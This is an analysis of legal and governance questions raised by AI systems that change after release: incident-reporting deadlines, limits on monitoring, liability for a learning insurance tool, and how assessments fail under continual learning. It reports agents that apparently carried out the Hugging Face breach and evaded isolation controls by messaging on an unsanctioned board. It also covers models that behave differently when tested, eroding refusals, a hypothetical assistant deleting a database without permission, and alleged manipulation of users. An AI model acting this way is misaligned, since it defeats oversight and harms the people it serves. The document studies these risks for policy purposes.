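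OpenAI argues in its Frontier Governance Framework that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are better addressed by monitoring after release than by evaluating the model beforehand. This is sensible because an influence operation can consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless, and a test of the model would show only that it can write them.

Legislators also rely on this argument. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a finding that prompt incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains a nearly identical finding.

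Monitoring worked for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days. But the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations, and users disliked it enough to complain. A user who discovers that a coding assistant has become good at breaking into networks may be pleased, and has no reason to tell the developer.

### Who must report what, and when

The EU AI Act requires both monitoring and reporting. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could help in cases like CERRE's hospital example, where recalibrating one system makes another less reliable.

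The state laws focus on reporting and don't require developers to monitor released models in any particular way, though large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. The deadlines below come from the EU Act and its Code of Practice, the California act, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

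| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Regulator in the country where it happened | December 2027, when the high-risk rules start |
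| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents and possible corrections | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as theft of its weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | Same as Article 55 | August 2025 |
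| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | January 2027 |

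If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The term covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, if death or injury results. It also covers harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over the model if that causes death or injury. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

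New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls this a marked departure from the California law. When a model changes slowly, the start of the deadline matters more than its length, and every one of these deadlines starts when the company learns of the incident. If a model acquired a dangerous ability in March, somebody used it to cause harm in June, and the developer found out in November, a report in November would be on time. New York and Illinois make it harder for a company to gain time by prolonging its inquiry, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline. California's act refers only to "discovering" the incident.

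### Changes that have not yet caused harm

Suppose a laboratory runs its own coding agent on a frontier model. In January the agent cannot find serious security flaws in well-protected software. By September it can, because of scripts it has saved, and an engineer notices this while reading the agent's records. Nobody has yet used the ability in an attack.

The laboratory does not have to file an incident report in any of the three states, because no one has been harmed and the agent has not deceived anyone. The 24-hour rule does not apply, since it covers only critical safety incidents. Deception is the only category that covers near misses, and it concerns a model's propensity to evade control, so it would not cover a model that became far better at designing weapons without deceiving its developer. The laboratory might mention the discovery in its next quarterly summary to the state, but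 only if it has assessed the risk from its own staff's use of the agent.

The EU rules go further. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that finds out its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the regulator, even if nobody has been harmed. This duty would not normally cover a general coding agent.

The Code of Practice has the best provision for general-purpose models, because both near misses and material changes in capability can be grounds for updating the Model Report. The AI Office could therefore learn of the agent's new ability before an attack, but only if the engineer notices the change and the company agrees that it is material.

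Developers can also share information privately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed. The laboratory's discovery would fit the agreement well, but participation is voluntary and the institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement.

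Even when a developer files a report with a state, other companies may learn little from it. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states publish only anonymized summaries. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois has until January 2029 to publish its first. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw private, but a yearly summary comes too late for a competitor whose agent may be learning the same thing.

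### How long discovery took after the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model during a test. Although it had nothing to do with learning after release, its dates are a useful guide to how quickly a developer can find out what its own agents have done.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The full report followed on 26 August.

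If the breach had been a reportable incident, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. It probably did not qualify, because breaking into another company's computers is not enough without death, injury or enormous damage. California's deception category is the most plausible fit. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. This evaded a control, but whether it deceived OpenAI is arguable. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better, although it may not apply to an unreleased model.

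OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since introduced classifiers that read a model's internal activity for every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning on its most capable models and, since 7 August, for all use of Astra with tools.

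An alert within half an hour would be much better than one after seven days. But OpenAI decides which models need this monitoring partly by how capable it believes they are, so the monitoring depends on the assessment it is supposed to back up. If a cheaper model with light monitoring gradually became as good at cyberattacks as Astra, it would keep the light monitoring until somebody tested it again. Extending the strict version to every model would avoid this, but it would require a fifth more computing for each customer request, which is a lot for products that are mostly harmless.

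### What developers cannot see

OpenAI's framework lists several ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. Automated monitoring depends on access to what the system is doing, which developers often lack.

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can still run a classifier while it handles each request, but if it learns in December what behavior to look for, it cannot check whether that behavior was already present in June. Slow changes are easiest to find by comparing earlier and later behavior in this way.

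Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are even harder to monitor. A company can run a copy on its own computers, retrain it every night and give it a skill store without the original developer receiving any data. The Code suggests watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use a model. This may reveal a popular modified version, but not a private one. The developer also cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

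When a customer's agent keeps its memories on the customer's servers, the provider of a hosted model sees only the entries that the agent sends with each request. The provider might see one script from a library of a hundred scripts and never learn that three of them together can break into a network.

A provider can miss harm that is spread thinly over many users, even when it has all the data. Suppose people have 10 million health conversations a day with a chatbot, and an update raises the share that contain dangerous advice from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The update causes 100 extra cases a day. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 conversations a day would expect to find four bad ones in 40 days at the old rate and eight at the new rate. Even at the old rate, they would find eight or more about one time in 20, so they might reasonably do nothing. Over those 40 days, about 4,000 extra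 conversations would have contained dangerous advice.

Software could scan every conversation instead. But if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, mixed in with the 200 real cases. A real case may also not look like an incident, because a person who stops taking a medicine may fall ill weeks later and never connect it to the chatbot.

Reports from the public can fill some of these gaps. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where both developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A security researcher who found a dangerous modified copy of a frontier model could report it there, but only if the copy was involved in one of the four kinds of incident.

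### Finding the cause afterwards

A developer that knows about a harm still has to work out whether a change to its system caused it. Causation also matters legally, because Article 73 requires a provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

Suppose the hosted coding assistant deletes a customer's database without asking. The cause could be a stored note that the engineer was tired of permission requests, a tool result that had just described the database as a test copy, or the provider's update to the weights the night before.

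Qiu proposes a way to measure the effect of one item in a model's context. The investigator runs the same task many times with the full context $c$, then many times with item $i$ removed or replaced, and compares the average results:

$$\Delta U_i = \mathbb{E}[U(\tau) \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[U(\tau) \mid c \setminus \{i\}]$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happens in one run, and $U(\tau)$ is a score for how well it went. Suppose the score is 1 if the assistant asks before deleting and 0 otherwise. If it asks in 140 of 200 runs with the note and in 196 of 200 without it, then $\Delta U_i = 0.70 - 0.98 = -0.28$, so the note made the assistant 28 percentage points less likely to ask. The investigator can test the tool's effect by replacing its wrong answer with a correct one, and can test the update's effect by giving the same context to the previous weights.

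Each comparison requires records that the company must have kept from the start.

| Suspected cause | Records needed | Comparison | What the records expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | The exact context the model received, and the text, date and origin of each entry | Run again without the entry | Users' remarks, including those they have since deleted |
| Tool or saved skill | The command, the tool's reply, and the version of the script | Run again with a corrected reply or an older script | Customers' files, code and data |
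| Weight update | The weights of every version, and which version gave each answer | Run the same context on the earlier version | Little by themselves; much more if the company also keeps the training data |

A company that can train a model with 100 billion weights could easily store every version of it. Each version takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the 800 or so versions that a five-hour cycle produces in six months would need about 160 terabytes. Comparing versions would show which update changed the assistant's behavior, but to find out why, the company would also need the user sessions used for that update.

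The method has limits, some of which Qiu discusses. If two notes tell the assistant not to ask for permission, removing only one may make no difference, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither contributed. Testing every combination of ten entries takes 1,024 sets of runs, so Qiu suggests testing groups or random subsets instead. The method also measures only a change in probability. It cannot prove that the note caused this particular deletion, because the assistant sometimes deletes without asking even when the note is absent. Qiu's position paper reports no experiment, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues made much the same comparison by running every request with and without memory.

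### The privacy cost of keeping logs

A log good enough for this purpose contains nearly everything the user and the system exchanged. A chatbot's log may include details of users' illnesses, debts and quarrels at home, and a coding assistant's log includes the customer's source code and perhaps passwords. Such logs are attractive to thieves and to anyone who can get a court order for them.

Deletion is the hardest conflict to resolve. A user who deletes a memory entry expects it to be gone, but the entry may be the only evidence of why the assistant did something the week before. If the provider keeps a copy, the entry isn't fully deleted as the user expects, but if it keeps none, users can unintentionally destroy evidence about their own accidents.

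The EU Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other law, especially privacy law, requires otherwise. Six months would be enough for most sudden failures. But if a company deleted its logs as soon as it could, six months would be too short for an agent that learned a bad habit in January and caused harm in September. The Act sets no minimum retention period for ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, and the three state laws don't require developers to log how people use their models.

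A provider could reduce the cost by letting the customer keep the full record and storing only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the record. After an accident, the customer could hand over the record, and the provider could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. This would suit a company investigating one deleted database, but not the provider of the health chatbot, which could not detect a slow rise in dangerous advice from fingerprints alone.

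## Who is legally responsible when a system changes through use?

More than one party will often be responsible, and the injured person can usually choose whom to sue. The European Union's new product liability rules make it hard for a company to argue that its product became dangerous only after release, if it still controls the product. The rules cover injury and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or lost money. American courts would apply older rules on negligence and defective products, and they have only begun to hear cases about chatbots.

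### An insurance tool that learns to discriminate

Wilf-Townsend describes a laboratory that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialized tool. An insurance agent then uses the tool for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it illegally discriminates against clients.

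Suppose the agent often raises the tool's quotes for applicants from a few neighborhoods where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The tool learns from his changes, and over a year it overcharges 200 clients by €300 each, a total of €60,000.

The laboratory that developed the model, the software company that adapted it, and the insurance agent who used it could each be liable. The agent's corrections caused the change, but he did not intend it and cannot test a neural network. The laboratory knows how to run such tests, but the model did not discriminate when the laboratory supplied it. The software company falls in between, since it knows more about models than the agent does and more about insurance than the laboratory does.

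Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use separates control over a model from expertise about it. AI labs now have both, which makes them the obvious target for regulation. If users can permanently change what a model does, some control passes to people who cannot check the result, and developers may become harder to hold liable. Rules that target a company's development practices would also become weaker, because important changes would happen after development had ended.

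How far control is separated from expertise depends on how the product learns. A company that trains one set of weights for all its users, as Cursor does, keeps both. The separation is much greater if each customer has a private version that learns only from that customer.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Products released earlier stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software is a product under the Directive. The preamble, in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), adds that this includes software used over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts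 as a manufacturer.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable if that behavior causes harm. The wording does not depend on changes to weights or on training compute, so stored memory and saved skills plausibly count too. The companies' safety frameworks and the state frontier laws cover those changes much less clearly.

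Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. They lose this defense if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, even if it has not done so. For example, a company might release a health chatbot in January and adjust its weights every night. If by March the chatbot was telling some patients to stop taking their medicine, the company could not defend itself by showing that the January version gave good advice.

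The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the product, regardless of what its own staff knew. This defense generally looks weak for learning systems, because Shao and colleagues and others have shown that training on harmless tasks can make models less safe. It might succeed for a rare behavior that appeared only in one user's conversations. Member states may also remove the defense for some kinds of product.

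Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, the Directive uses that threshold. Otherwise, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard or increases the risk.

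Under the preamble to the European Union's new product liability directive, continuous learning can be a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as released on the date of the change. This restarts the ten-year period after which claims usually expire, and it could bring an older product under the new rules. If a chatbot went on sale in November 2026, just before those rules start to apply, and its learning changed it substantially the following summer, an injured person could argue that the summer version was a new product and therefore covered.

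A modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This rule makes sense for a car with new brakes, but it is hard to apply to a neural network, because training for one task can change behavior on another.

The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so an injured person could sue both the laboratory and the software company and recover the full amount from either. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The laboratory would not be liable if the defect came from the design of the software company's tool. Neither company can limit by contract what it owes the injured person, but the software company can agree not to seek a contribution from a very small supplier.

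The Directive also makes such cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This matters when a product's weights change every night, because a patient could hardly identify which update caused the bad advice.

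None of this helps the 200 overcharged clients, because their loss is purely economic. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. According to its preamble, discrimination, privacy violations and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so if a coding assistant deleted a software firm's database, the firm would get nothing under these rules either.

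### When a modifier becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act determines who must meet the Act's duties after a change, but not who pays compensation. As CERRE explains, another party becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it generally has to cooperate with the new provider and share information.

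The Act lists assessing risk and setting prices for individuals as high-risk purposes in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. If the agent sells life insurance, the software company is probably the provider of a high-risk system and the agent is its deployer. Article 25 would make the agent the provider if he made a substantial modification to the system, but it is unclear whether simply using a tool that learns counts as one. The better reading is that the software company made the change, because it designed the learning process and decided which corrections the tool would learn from. An agent who deliberately retrained the tool would have to carry out a conformity assessment as its provider, which is far beyond what a small insurance office can do.

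These duties will not apply until December 2027. After that, they could also help an injured person, because a product that breaches a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims that depend on someone's fault, would have been more relevant to the overcharged clients. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Clients who want to sue the software company for carelessness must therefore rely on national law, which differs between countries.

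### American law on products altered after sale

A person who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and caused the injury by breaching it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defenses, a defendant breaches this duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. Strict liability, which courts apply to some defective products, does not require proof of carelessness.

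An alteration after sale makes both claims harder to win. Many states started from a rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, that applies strict liability to products that reach the user without substantial change. If someone removes the guard from a saw and another person is injured, the manufacturer can argue that the alteration caused the injury. In California and many other states, this defense works only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen the alteration.

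This rule is hard to apply to a product that learns. Its weights or memories differ from those the company supplied, which looks like an alteration, but the company built it to change in this way. An injured person could argue that the defect was the learning process, which was in the product from the start. This argument seems stronger than the claim that the product was altered, at least if the company chose what the product would learn from and set no limits. It is much weaker if the customer bypassed the company's limits. Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product under this rule.

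The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those verbs cover the laboratory, the software company and the agent. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed an earlier version of the bill and wrote that it removed a theoretical defense that nobody appeared to have used in California, but left the basis of liability unchanged. As an example of the defense, the committee cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not responsible for its chatbot's false promise of a discount. The trade group TechNet feared that the bill would impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI, but the committee rejected this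 reading.

Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The software company could not argue that the tool had taught itself to discriminate and that nobody was to blame, but it could argue that it had no way to foresee what one agent's corrections would teach the tool. For systems that learn, this second argument is the more important one. It should get weaker as evidence accumulates, because a company that has read about Composer learning bad habits from its users can hardly claim that this kind of learning is unforeseeable.

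### Lawsuits over chatbots that adapt to their users

Plaintiffs have reason to describe memory as a design feature, because a company cannot easily blame users for altering a product it designed to remember them. Matthew and Maria Raine took this approach when they sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son. Their complaint lists persistent memory among the features they say made him dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product, among other things.

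According to press accounts, later suits are more about flattery and conversations that changed over months than about memory itself. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent.

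Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on the same day. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, expect the suits to join a coordinated proceeding that already includes many complaints. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis.

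In another of the four suits, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT steered him towards harmful ideas over three months. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says police investigators named prolonged exposure to "personalized" philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. No court has made such a finding, and a conversation can become personal without any stored memory.

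The version a court examines also matters in a suit filed in late October. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan that took her off her medication over about 25 days before she died in February. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI had not yet answered in court. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, which it removed from the consumer app the day after her death. Later improvements don't show that a product was safe when someone was harmed. To test a claim about memory, a court would need the model's weights and stored memory entries from that time, and the company may have kept neither.

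Even with those records, plaintiffs who blame memory would have to prove that it made a difference. In experiments by Jain, Park and colleagues, the effect of memory varied so much between models that a court could not assume memory had caused a particular death.

### The insurance case in Europe and California

The overcharged clients' easiest claim in Europe is against the agent or the insurer he works for. An EU directive from 2000 bans racial discrimination in services offered to the public, including practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage, so the clients would not have to prove intent. In California they would rely on state insurance and civil rights law, and some of those claims require proof of intent, which would be hard to find here. Claims for negligence or a defective product would also be difficult because American courts are reluctant to award damages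 for purely financial loss. The law firm LCW warns in *AB 316 defendant in a civil lawsuit cannot shift liability to AI* that employers may be liable for discrimination by an AI tool they use, and an insurance agent would probably face the same argument.

The location of the weights affects the companies behind the agent more than it affects the agent himself.

| | Software company hosts the weights | Weights are on the agent's own computer |
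|---|---|---|
| Europe | The software company controls the learning. For life or health insurance it is normally the provider under the AI Act and must answer for a change outside its documented limits. | The software company remains the provider if the tool learns as designed. The agent may become the provider if he retrains it himself. |
| California | The software company cannot blame the AI. It can deny that the change was foreseeable, but it had the data to notice it. | The software company can also argue that the agent altered the product and that he was at fault. This is weaker if the tool came with learning switched on. |

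Product liability would matter much more if the tool caused an injury. For example, the tool might also advise health insurance clients on whether to see a doctor, and learn from the agent to play symptoms down. A client who delayed treatment and suffered lasting harm could claim under the new EU Directive. If the software company hosts the tool, it would find it very hard to avoid liability by blaming changes after release.

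If the tool runs on the agent's computer, the software company keeps control under the European Union's definition as long as it can still send updates. If the agent had copied the weights, disconnected the tool and retrained it himself, the company could argue that the defect arose outside its control. The agent might then count as the manufacturer, though it is uncertain whether using a modified tool only in his own office would be enough.

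### Developer, modifier or both?

The best argument for making developers liable is that they can prevent harm at the lowest cost. They can limit what a product learns, test new versions and spread the cost over thousands of customers. If developers weren't liable for changes caused by customers' use, they would have a reason to leave the riskiest changes to customers. Developers are also more likely to have enough money to pay damages. But they cannot supervise a model they no longer host, and unlimited liability might lead them to block useful learning or refuse to publish model weights.

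Putting liability on the modifier works well for deliberate changes. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding someone liable if they retrain a model to do something illegal, though he also asks how much responsibility should remain with a developer that made the change possible. The argument is much weaker for the insurance agent. He could have noticed a pattern in his own corrections, but the threat of a large bill would not teach him to audit a model. If he went bankrupt, the clients might not be paid.

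Shared liability matches the facts better. Suppose a court found the software company 60% responsible for the €60,000 loss, the agent 30% and the laboratory 10%. Their shares would be €36,000, €18,000 and €6,000. If each owed only its own share and the agent could not pay, the clients would lose €18,000. Under joint liability, the software company would have to cover the agent's share, and the clients would recover the full loss. However, working out the percentages would be expensive and require good records of what changed the tool, and each defendant would have reason to blame the others.

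For products that learn by design, the company that designs and runs the learning process should bear the loss first, and recover part of it from a customer who bypassed its limits. In the insurance case, that would usually be the software company, because it chose to let the tool learn from agents' corrections and could have compared quotes for similar clients from different neighborhoods before each new version went into use. The laboratory should pay only if something was wrong with the model it supplied.

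This solution fails if there is no such company. The new EU Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. It is not yet clear when that exemption covers a model whose weights anyone can download. If an agent built his own tool from such a model and let it learn, an injured client might be able to sue only the agent. Member states may compensate people through a public or industry scheme when no liable party can pay, but the Directive does not require them to set one up.

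## Which assessment duties would fail if frontier products learned continually?

Which duties would fail depends on whether all users share one set of changing weights or each user has a separate set. If they share one set, three of the seven main types of duty in the frameworks and laws would weaken because tests would lag behind the product. The other four would largely hold. If each user has separate weights, duties to test or describe a particular version would fail, since no company could examine a million versions closely. In both cases, duties that bind the company itself, such as keeping to a reporting schedule, would hold up better.

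This section is a forecast, since no leading general-purpose product is known to learn continually. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continual learning would invalidate the main tools for checking AI systems, but thinks it is "pretty far" off by AI standards.

### What a test result assumes

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evaluations depend on the assumptions that a result for the released version still describes the system months later and that it describes the system every user gets. A shared model that learned every night would break the first assumption, and a model that learned separately from each user would break both.

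The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a test result could become outdated without anyone intending it. In its example, some users object when a coding assistant refuses a request, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that people who object usually have a good reason, so it gives way more easily, including to people who are lying. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* similarly predicts that enough updates would make a model forget its initial training even if its users meant well.

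The initiative also worries that a model could learn to recognize tests by their formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously during them. A new test would then be misleading too. This risk is more speculative than the erosion of refusals, because a model trained on ordinary conversations but not on the testers' conversations would learn little about tests.

Some side effects would be hard to look for. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often, a harmless change that no tester would have thought to check for.

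Goemans and colleagues make a broader argument and reach a milder conclusion, that other kinds of oversight should supplement tests of models rather than replace them. Assessment before release works only if the developer can anticipate what people will later get out of the model, and they think this is already getting harder for models with fixed weights, because users add tools and extra computing time. Continual learning would make it harder still, since testers would also have to predict what the model was going to learn. They discuss continual learning only briefly, mentioning that malicious users could poison the data a model learns from.

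Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns, which they call its trajectory. Testers would put many copies through long simulated histories, pause the learning at intervals, and measure what each copy could do and tended to do. They would then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a copy in real use will change.

The method could fail in two ways. Small differences between histories might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. A system might also have several stable patterns of behavior. Every simulated copy could then settle into a good one while an untested history leads to a bad one, so no number of good runs can prove that no bad pattern exists. The paper bases this part of its argument on analogies with other complex systems and has no experiment showing how often either problem occurs in language models.

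### One model that changes for everyone

Suppose a laboratory updates one shared model every night, and a full assessment takes 30 days. The testers copy the model on 1 March and report on 31 March, when users have a version 30 updates newer. If the next assessment starts immediately, its report comes out on 30 April and describes the 31 March version. The latest report therefore always describes a version 30 to 59 updates behind the one in use.

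Whether this matters depends on how much the model changes. If the 1 March version complied with 1% of harmful requests and each update added 0.2 percentage points, the rate would be 7% when the report came out and 12.8% on the day before the next report.

A quick nightly test could catch gradual drift if the laboratory compares each version with the one it fully assessed. For example, if the fully assessed 1 March version complied with about five of 500 harmful requests and the next night's version with about six, the difference would look like chance. After 30 nights at that rate, the number would be about 35. But quick tests cannot replace the full assessment. To learn whether a model gives a novice real help with a weapon, testers may have to watch people attempt difficult tasks with and without the model, and more computing power would not shorten those trials.

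Testing more often can also reveal problems that occasional tests miss. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) compared checks after every update with checks after every 10, 100 and 1,000 updates, on small image-recognition benchmarks. Frequent checks revealed sharp drops in performance after the network moved to a new task, but they required a lot of computation. This finding would matter more for a model that changed its weights while answering people than for a product updated nightly, whose users get only the version that exists in the morning.

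### A million versions

Now suppose that each of a million users has separate weights, which learn only from that person. The laboratory picks 300 versions at random and tests whether they will write malware that the original model refused to write. None does. If a share $p$ of all versions would write it, the chance that 300 random picks miss every one of them is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest share that still has a 5% chance of escaping notice is given by

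$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.01.$$

The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of versions are unsafe, which could mean nearly 10,000 versions. To lower that limit to 100, it would have to test about 30,000 versions without finding a failure. If an automated test took an hour, 1,000 machines could do this in 30 hours. If an expert needed a day for each version, one person would need about 120 years.

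Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the test catches every unsafe version. If it caught only half, the limit would double to about 20,000. The result also applies only to the versions as they were on the night of the test, and all of them may change the next day.

Random sampling is especially bad at finding deliberate misuse. If 20 of the million users were steering their versions towards writing malware, a sample of 300 would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Users could also make a model dangerous by accident. Wilf-Townsend, who expects at least as many models as users, gives the example of a model in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory that slowly becomes better at helping with biological weapons.

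Separate weights do have a safety advantage, because anything harmful a model learns from one user stays in that user's version. In a shared model, one person's poisoned data could affect everyone. A company that hosts separate versions can also reset one without erasing what the others have learned.

### Testing each duty

The table applies both cases to the main duties in the companies' frameworks, the EU AI Act and the state laws. "Holding" means the duty would still largely serve its purpose, and "failing" means a company could comply fully and still reveal almost nothing about the product in use.

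| Duty | One shared model | Separate weights for each user | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Weakened | Failing | It covers the starting version, which users soon leave behind |
| Model documentation | Weakened | Failing | Behavior changes faster than anyone can describe it |
| Compute thresholds | Holding for models already above them | Weakened | They count training but do not measure what the model learned |
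| Modification triggers | Weakened | Failing | Somebody has to measure a version to know that it has changed enough |
| Calendar reports | Holding | Weakened | The deadline arrives even if nobody has noticed a change |
| Audits of a company's compliance | Holding | Weakened | The company's records show what it did, if it has them |
| Published frameworks | Holding | Weakened | They bind the company, but only for what it controls |

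A pre-release assessment would still stop a company from releasing a model that was dangerous from the start. But it would be much weaker evidence about the model a few months later, particularly if the company's case for safety depended on the model refusing harmful requests.

Documentation has to identify the model version it describes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative finds no natural boundary, such as a million or 10 million interactions, at which a continually learning model becomes a new version. If all users share one model, the company could date each night's weights. If copies of the model learn separately, a firm that built a product on the model would receive a description of only the starting version. Documentation could still explain how the model learns and from what data.

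Compute thresholds are where the sources seem too pessimistic. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could be the "nail in the coffin" for rules that apply to particular models, partly because training compute would become a worse guide to what a model can do. That is a good reason not to use compute to judge how dangerous a version has become. But a model above the threshold at release stays above it, so the threshold would still identify the companies with the largest models.

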